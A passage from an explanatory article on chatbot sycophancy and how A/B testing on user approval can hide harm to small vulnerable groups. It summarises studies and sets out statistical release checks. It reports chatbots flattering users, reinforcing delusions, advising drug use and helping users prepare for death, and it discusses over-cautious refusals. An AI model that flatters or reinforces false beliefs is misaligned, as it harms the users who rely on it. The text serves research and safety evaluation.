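Finally, 500 people tried the sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs without knowing which was which, then chose one to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI. Because it was the first choice of a majority, it would also win a side-by-side vote against either alternative. A company that relied on such votes would therefore release it, even though nearly half the participants preferred one of the others. People who chose the sycophantic AI tended to say that it understood them best and was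 easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging AI valued its objectivity.

### Users who benefit, or say they do

Other experiments have found benefits. Tappin describes one that assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount after talking to GPT-3 as after talking to the stranger, and didn't fall in the other two groups. In a second experiment in the same study, people who talked to GPT-4 each day for a week were less lonely on most days than people who didn't. Tappin criticises the study's design and points out that none of its experiments compared a chatbot with friends or family.

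A chatbot may help someone who would otherwise spend the evening alone but harm someone who would otherwise have called a friend. The effect depends on what each person would have done without the chatbot. Companies don't record that, so a breakdown by age, country or amount of use could miss the difference entirely.

Some people also want an assistant to flatter them even when they know it is doing so. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users in the second half of 2025. They report that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirmation on purpose. They conclude that removing sycophancy altogether may be a mistake.

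That conclusion relies on users' self-reports, and a crisis may impair their judgement. Still, someone who wants affirmation and recognises it as affirmation is closer to having a considered preference than someone who presses thumbs-up in the moment. They would be closer still if they also knew how months of affirmation would affect them.

Other people on the same forum recognised the flattery and suffered from it. One user with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT supplied statistics about illnesses whenever asked, which kept the anxiety going, and then offered more. Noshin and colleagues also found many people who were just annoyed by praise before every answer. People who post about sycophancy are unlikely to be typical, so the study can't show how many users react in each way. But its findings make it hard to treat "vulnerable users" as one segment, because some of them want the affirmation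 that others blame for making them worse.

### Delusions without a vulnerable user

The harmed users may not be a distinct type of person. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was living in a false universe. He took more ketamine on the chatbot's advice and cut ties with his family. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, describe his case and cite the Human Line Project, which has documented almost 300 like it. They ask whether a perfectly rational person could fall into such a spiral.

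In one model, a user wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which they are. She starts undecided. In each round she voices an opinion, and the more strongly she believes something, the more likely she is to voice it. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one of them. An impartial reply picks one at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, even if the chatbot has to invent it. The user assumes that every reply is impartial and updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

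Each reply multiplies the odds in favour of the side it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Starting from even odds, the user becomes more than 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous once she has received twelve more replies for that view than against it, because the odds are then 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1. If the chatbot is always impartial, the chance that this ever happens is (0.4/0.6)¹², or about 0.8%.

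Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, each reply confirmed what the simulated user had just said and made the user more likely to say it again. About half of these users became almost certain of a falsehood, while the rest became almost certain of the truth for equally bad reasons. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, false certainty was significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

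Requiring the chatbot to report only real evidence reduced the problem but didn't remove it. At least one of the two pieces of evidence points the wrong way 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), so the chatbot can often support a false opinion with a true but misleading fact. An impartial chatbot would report a misleading fact only 40% of the time.

Warning users also helped. Users who suspected flattery and tried to estimate how much they were getting were much less likely to become convinced of the falsehood. But when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, they still became convinced more often than they did with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, they usually noticed the flattery and stopped trusting the replies.

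In this model, all users of a given chatbot start out identical. Some learn the truth and others become deluded because of the evidence that comes up by chance and the opinions they happen to voice early on. If real spirals worked this way, a company that sorted its users by diagnosis, age or past behaviour before a test would find the harm spread evenly among the groups. It would have to look for a pattern in conversations instead, such as a belief that grows stronger each time the assistant confirms it. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in real conversations that carried a risk of false belief. Most of these conversations escalated as users built on what Claude had confirmed.

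The model shows that people can be at risk without being irrational or ill, but some people may still be at much greater risk than others. Spirals are rarer in the model when users start out more confident of the truth. In Anthropic's data, conversations carried a moderate or severe risk more often the more vulnerable the user seemed.

Chandra and colleagues also treat their rational user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist, which is doubtful because the simulated user hears only from the chatbot and, unless warned, trusts it completely. A real person can ask a friend or ignore the chatbot, and a person too stubborn to learn much from any conversation may be safer than a perfectly rational one.

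### From one group to the overall metric

Rare harm would barely move average approval, even if the affected users were furious. If conversations with a severe risk of false belief made up 0.076% of rated conversations, and every one went from a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down, approval would fall by less than 0.08 percentage points. With approval at around 80%, an A/B test would need more than four million rated conversations for each version to detect such a fall reliably. A company that examined the affected users' ratings separately would see the harm only if those users gave low ratings.

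The evidence is strongest for this step, which follows from simple arithmetic when the group is small. There is also fairly good evidence that people approve of flattery, including a randomised comparison in which flattery left them less satisfied with their social lives. But that result is an average over a representative sample, and a person in crisis might react differently. The evidence that assistants make a particular group worse off is the weakest, because it consists mostly of correlations, case reports and conversations that look dangerous.

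None of these studies demonstrates all three for a single release. The April 2025 GPT-4o update, which test users liked, is the closest case, but many of the crises later blamed on ChatGPT involved other versions, and nobody has published how the people concerned rated their conversations. In Anthropic's data, the share of rated conversations that were risky rose around the time the company released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. However, the rise was gradual and the mix of people giving ratings may have changed, so Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to either model. Ibrahim and colleagues controlled which AI each person received, but they created their versions with written instructions and didn't test an actual update.

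To learn how a new version of an assistant affects both users' ratings and their well-being, a company would have to assign users at random to the old or new version, then track both measures for long enough to see harm. Phang and colleagues argue that people should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and agree to take part. Some of the people most at risk would probably decline or drop out.

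## Checking groups before a release

Companies can rarely delay an update for a trial like that. Before a release, they can still break down their A/B test results by group, try the new version on simulated users from groups that the test would barely include, and decide which results would stop the launch. Any of these checks can miss a harmed group or wrongly flag an unharmed one.

### Choosing the groups

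An analyst who looks at enough groups after a test will find one that seems to have suffered, so the company should list the groups before the test, along with the measure it will use for each and the size of loss that would matter. The list should cover traits, patterns of use and situations, though situations such as a bereavement or a manic episode are the hardest to plan for.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that the estimates may change as its methods improve.

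Sorting users by their behaviour before the test prevents the new version from moving people between groups, but it misses anyone whose situation changes during the test. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support. Most had started with practical tasks for work or school and moved on to personal matters so gradually that many didn't notice. Sorting them by their early conversations would have put most of them among the homework and email users.

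An analyst can sort people by the first message they send after the test begins, because neither version has replied yet and later messages may already reflect the version's influence. Another option is to treat a user's situation, such as mania, as a result of the test and count how many users on each version show signs of it. If 0.07% show signs of mania on the old version, a test with about 34,000 users on each version would probably detect a doubling. Detecting a 10% increase would take about 2.4 million users on each version.

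### How many users a test needs

When a measure records success or failure for each user, statisticians often use a rule of thumb:

users on each version ≈ 16 × p(1 − p)/d².

Here p is the success rate on the old version and d is the change to detect. With that many users, a test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size d. (The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.)

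If the old version helps 60% of users, detecting a 2-point change takes 16 × 0.24/0.0004 = 9,600 users on each version. Detecting a 20-point change takes only 96. These users must all belong to the group being checked, so a test that draws users at random needs far more people when the group is small.

| Group's share of users | Users on each version to detect 2 points | Users on each version to detect 20 points |
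|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9,600 | 96 |
| 1% | 960,000 | 9,600 |
| 0.07% | 13.7 million | 137,000 |

According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so OpenAI could run even the largest of these tests, but most other companies couldn't. The figures in the table also apply only if there is a result for every user. If only one in ten leaves a rating, every figure must be multiplied by ten.

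A company that can recognise a group in advance can include more people from that group in the test. This is reasonable for Spanish speakers, but for people in a manic episode it means exposing more of them to a version that may harm them. Even the smallest test in the table would give about 96 of them the new version. If the 20-point loss were confirmed, about 19 more of them would have gone without help than on the old version. This risk is a good reason to try simulated users first.

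### False alarms among many groups

When an update has no effect, a test at the 5% significance level still raises a false alarm one time in twenty. With 50 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Real groups overlap, which usually lowers that chance, but 50 tests still produce two or three false alarms on average.

The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each group's result has to be significant at the 0.1% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but detecting the same loss takes more than twice as many users. That is a poor trade for a release check, because a false alarm may take a few days to investigate, while a missed loss could cost someone their savings.

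False-discovery control is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. Analysts often use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For each group, they calculate a p-value, the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the update had no effect. They sort the 50 p-values from smallest to largest and compare each with a rising limit. Limits of 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 and so on keep the expected share of false alarms to 10%. Analysts find the last p-value within its limit and flag that group and all those before it.

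Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.003, 0.005, 0.007 and 0.03, and all the rest exceed their limits. The procedure flags four groups, while the stricter correction would flag only one.

Partial pooling deals with a related problem, that small groups often show large changes by chance. It moves each group's estimate towards the overall result:

pooled estimate = w × group's result + (1 − w) × overall result.

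The weight w is the variance of the true effects across groups, divided by that variance plus the variance due to sampling. It is small when a group has few users. Suppose true effects typically differ from the average by 2 points, and the overall effect is a gain of 1 point. In a group with 500 users on each version, w is about 0.29, so an observed loss of 10 points becomes an estimated loss of about 2. With 50,000 users on each version, w is about 0.98 and the estimate hardly changes.

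The method assumes that the true effects cluster around the average, but a group that reacts in the opposite way to everyone else may not fit that pattern. If the group of 500 had really lost 20 points and the data showed it, the pooled estimate would be a loss of only about 5. Analysts looking for such reversals should therefore keep the original figure beside the pooled one.

### Searching for groups that nobody listed

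A causal forest is a program that searches test results for groups the company didn't think of. It builds many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits users in two by a recorded feature, such as language or usual hour of use, choosing the split where the update's effect differs most between the two sides. In the common "honest" version, each tree uses half of its data to choose the splits and the other half to estimate the effects, so a split that looks good by chance doesn't also inflate the estimated effect. Averaging over all the trees gives a predicted effect for each user.

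Any search for the worst-affected group will also pick up chance differences. If an update had no effect on anyone, the worst of 50 groups with 500 users on each version would still typically show a loss of about 7 points. Analysts therefore need to confirm what they find on users who played no part in the search. They can apply the finished forest to these users, select the 5% with the worst predictions, and compare the two versions among them. Because the company assigned versions at random, this comparison is as sound as the original A/B test.

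The forest can only use features that the company records, and its results depend on how success is measured. If the measure is approval, people whom the model has learned to exploit may appear to benefit most. Analysts should also examine conversations from groups with unusually large gains.

### The same request from different users

To test whether replies are sound, a company has to judge them by something other than user approval. One method is to send a model the same request with one detail of the user's profile changed, such as their level of education. A grader who can't see the profile marks each reply as sound or unsound. Because a model's replies vary at random, testers also repeat the request with the profile unchanged to see how often the grade changes anyway.

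Comparing replies in pairs takes relatively little data. Suppose testers send the same 1,000 requests with each of two profiles, and the second profile gets a worse reply on 30, a better one on 10, and the same grade on the rest. If the profile made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur only about 0.2% of the time. The testers have detected a 2-point loss with 1,000 requests, while an A/B test would need 9,600 users on each version. However, the result applies only to the profiles and requests they chose.

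Some profiles are based on real people's ratings. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used 6,474 replies that 90 people had rated from 1 to 5 while planning recipes, gifts, trips or ways to learn a skill. A language model summarised how each person had rated replies in other kinds of task, then used the summary to predict their ratings in a new one. The predictions correlated with the actual ratings at 0.36, compared with 0.21 for the best general-purpose judge that was given no information about the person.

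The predictor was poor at identifying replies that dissatisfied someone. It scored 0.37 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. If it made both kinds of error equally often, it would catch 37% of those replies, and 63% of its alarms would be false. Simply reusing a person's ratings of similar past replies gave a correlation of 0.33. Much of the predictor's agreement with users' ratings may therefore come from how generously each person rates, which doesn't help compare two assistants with the same users.

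Wang and colleagues then inserted replies from different models at the same 300 points in the recorded conversations and predicted how satisfied each person would be. They describe this as a screening step that can't replace asking users. The conversations were in Chinese, and many of the participants were students. Even a perfect version of this method would measure only satisfaction. It could reveal an unhappy minority, but it would also score flattering replies highly for people who enjoy flattery.

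### Long conversations with simulated users

Each reply in a conversation can look acceptable even when the whole exchange does harm. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin et al., 2026) argues that mental health risks often build up gradually, but that most safety tests grade only the end of a conversation. The paper recommends recording when a model first confirms a delusion, whether it later challenges the user's belief, and how long it keeps offering help.

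Psychosis-bench, which one of the co-authors helped create, tracks such changes over 12-turn scenarios. SIM-VAIL combines five psychiatric vulnerabilities, including mania, with six user aims, such as getting agreement with a belief or help with a risky act, in conversations of up to ten turns. Real spirals can take hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks, so Morrin recommends checking short tests against much longer ones.

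OpenAI says its newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of replies during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model, Digital Trends reports. At the 99% rate, if failures were independent, about 33% of 40-reply conversations would contain at least one failure. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make that share smaller, but a per-reply rate doesn't measure clustering.

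In August 2026 Transluce published a much larger evaluation, with more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 157 users in crisis and 77 variants of models from eight developers. Automated judges looked for 14 behaviours that Transluce defined with over 30 clinical experts. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of conversations, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. A few of the newest models still helped users prepare for death when the request looked like a practical task, such as writing a farewell note.

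Transluce gave every model the same simulated users, which made the comparison fairer than one based on real traffic. It used anonymised data from OpenAI and Anthropic to make these users more realistic, and humans checked some of the judges' labels. But many of the users were deliberately difficult cases, so the rates don't show how often real people receive such replies. Transluce also had to test the older models through the developer API, where they may have behaved differently from the public chatbots.

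The best model overall may not be the best for every group. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations and found that the rankings changed with the user's age. The majority vote of expert reviewers matched the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they examined, with a kappa of 0.667 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

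### Expert grading

Clinicians can recognise problems that users miss, but they don't always agree. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 replies to people in serious distress. They found 39–52% fewer undesired replies from the October 2025 version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. They agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time. If half the replies were desirable, they would agree about 50% of the time by chance.

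OpenAI used automated tests to compare the October version of GPT-5 with the August version. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the share of replies that followed the company's rules rose from 27% to 92%. In the tests of emotional reliance, it rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI had selected conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, but it doesn't say in its post whether it based the selection on failures of the August version. If it did, almost any different model would have scored better, even if it was no safer overall.

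The average score on a benchmark can also hide a small group's results. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) examines HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations, and identifies 332 about mental health. Postpartum depression accounts for 26.8% of these and psychosis for 0.9%, or about three conversations. Average scores for mental health were within 0.05 of the overall scores, but neither average could show whether a model had become worse for people with psychosis.

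OpenAI's MentalHealthBench covers a wider range of cases. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that the benchmark contains 1,215 synthetic conversations, of which 28.3% are emergencies and 53.5% are not acute. The users include teenagers, carers and clinicians. For each conversation, two specialists independently wrote marking criteria and a third reviewed them. GPT-5.6 Sol then graded the replies. As Diario TI points out, OpenAI designed the test, chose the grader and published the scores, so the results aren't independent clinical validation.

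### Classifying real conversations

Simulated users can only reveal problems that their designers thought to include, so a company also needs evidence from real conversations. A language model can classify these, as in the OpenAI and Anthropic studies, and pass on only the totals. The company can protect users further by withholding any total that covers only a few people. The totals can show how often each version encouraged a delusion, so the company can compare two versions without using ratings or having staff read the conversations.

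As in Anthropic's study, classification errors matter more when the situation is rare. At a rate of 0.07%, 700 of a million users would show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that flags 95% of them and 1% of everyone else would flag 665 people correctly and about 9,990 wrongly.

Only 6% of the people in that group would belong there. If a new version's success rate fell by 20 points for those people and rose by 2 points for everyone else in the group, the group's overall rate would rise by about 0.6 points. The breakdown would hide the harm just as the overall average did.

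A stricter classifier might catch only half of the true cases but wrongly flag just one in 10,000 other users. The group would then contain 350 true cases and about 100 false ones, and the same update would show a loss of about 15 points. But the people it missed might have subtler symptoms and react differently. A company that wants to offer help to people in danger would need a less strict classifier, because a person it misses could die.

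### Following up on outcomes

A transcript doesn't show what happened to the person afterwards. Morrin points out that people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and that some of the highest-risk patients say the least. The article recommends asking people after a conversation how certain they are of their beliefs, whether they would consider contrary evidence, and how strongly they want to continue. Researchers would then follow these people's sleep and behaviour.

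For serious harm, Morrin proposes that clinicians report suspected cases and that patients be able to donate their transcripts. With consent, researchers could link these to health records, such as hospital admissions, in a secure system. This could help establish how common serious harm is, but it would be too slow to inform a decision on whether to release next month's update.

A quicker option is to keep a random group of users on the old version for a few months after a launch. The company could then ask people on both versions whether they acted on the assistant's advice and how it turned out. If people with the worst outcomes were less likely to answer, the survey would understate the harm.

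### Rules for a release

A guardrail metric is one that must not get worse if an update is to be released, even if the main metric improves. When a company applies guardrails to user groups, it needs to set a margin, which is the largest loss it will accept in each group. It also needs to decide whether to release an update when the evidence is unclear.

A lenient rule stops a release only if the test finds a statistically significant loss. This gives small groups little protection. With 100 users on each version, a real loss of 10 points would be significant only about 30% of the time.

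A strict rule allows a release only if the data rule out a loss larger than the margin. Suppose the margin is 5 points and a group has 500 users on each version. If the group shows no change, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 6, so the update still fails. With about 1,500 users on each version, a harmless update would pass 80% of the time.

That is still not enough if the company applies the strict rule to many groups. With 50 independent groups, a harmless update would pass in all of them about once in 70,000 attempts. Raising that chance to 90% would take about 4,500 users from each group on each version. The company could reserve the strict rule for a few groups at risk of irreversible harm and use the lenient rule with false-discovery control for the rest. For groups too small to test this way, it could require a minimum score on simulated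 conversations.

Losses to the same group can still add up over many updates, even if each loss is within the margin, so the company should also compare each new version with a much earlier one.

Some problems don't yet have a metric. A qualitative veto lets experienced testers block a release because something about the model seems wrong, as OpenAI's Model Behavior team felt about HH. This only works if managers can't overrule the testers because the A/B test looks good.

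### OpenAI's commitment and later releases

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. It said that hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems could block a release, and that it would act on proxy measurements or qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also planned to add sycophancy tests and, in some cases, an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try the unfinished chatbot. These volunteers may include few of the people most at risk from it.

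OpenAI has since added tests, but its later documents on them don't describe a case where a qualitative objection stopped a launch. OpenAI didn't announce until October 2025, after GPT-5 had become the default model, that its standard tests for future models would cover emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies.

OpenAI's system card addendum for GPT-5.1 confirms that these tests were part of the company's safety review before deployment. OpenAI's main score for the tests checks only whether a reply contains something its policies prohibit, so an unhelpful reply could still pass.

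User demand also influenced how long GPT-4o stayed available. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that OpenAI tried to retire it in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after a backlash. OpenAI retired it in February 2026, officially because use had declined. According to the Wall Street Journal, officials had also said in internal meetings that they had trouble containing its potential for harm. The May 2025 commitment covered new launches, so it didn't clearly apply to restoring an old model. Withdrawing the model may have harmed some people too, since one user told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide.

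Less is publicly known about other developers' release rules. In December 2025, Anthropic published results from multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm, but Morrin notes that it gave only overall scores. Meta's character team adopted a warning rule for reward-model win rates, but the rule doesn't check whether any group of users loses.

### Privacy and over-caution

Checking for harm to vulnerable users can mean inferring things they never chose to disclose. To compare two versions of an assistant, a company can count conversations with signs of mania without recording who had them. It needs to link those signs to a person only if it wants the assistant to respond to them later.

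OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's own evaluations, so some evidently contain mistakes, which could make ChatGPT unnecessarily cautious with some users.

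Such notes could also give a model in training a clear cue for targeted flattery, so a company should remove them from any conversations it uses to train on ratings.

The harm from over-caution depends on how the assistant responds. In the example of a million users, the less strict classifier flagged 665 true cases and about 9,990 false ones. Suppose a cautious reply gives each true case 10 units of benefit and does each false case 0.1 units of harm, because that person has to read an extra sentence. The total benefit is then 6,650 units and the total harm about 1,000. If the assistant instead refuses to answer, and this does each false case 1 unit of harm, the total harm rises to about 9,990. Weak evidence may be enough to justify asking a gentle question or giving a helpline number, but refusing to help requires stronger evidence.

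Refusals may not help the people at risk either. Morrin compares an abrupt refusal to a therapist walking out when a conversation gets difficult, and cites research linking early endings in therapy to worse outcomes. This doesn't prove that chatbot refusals do harm. Several people in the study by Vecchione and colleagues used chatbots because they couldn't afford therapy or didn't want to burden their friends. Telling them to seek help elsewhere might leave them with no support.

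OpenAI also tested whether safety summaries made ordinary conversations worse, and found no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. But this result is another average, and most everyday conversations look nothing like a crisis, so the summaries would rarely affect them. A nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist writing about suicide is much more likely to get an overcautious reply. A company could treat such users as a separate segment, with a guardrail on how often the assistant refuses them.
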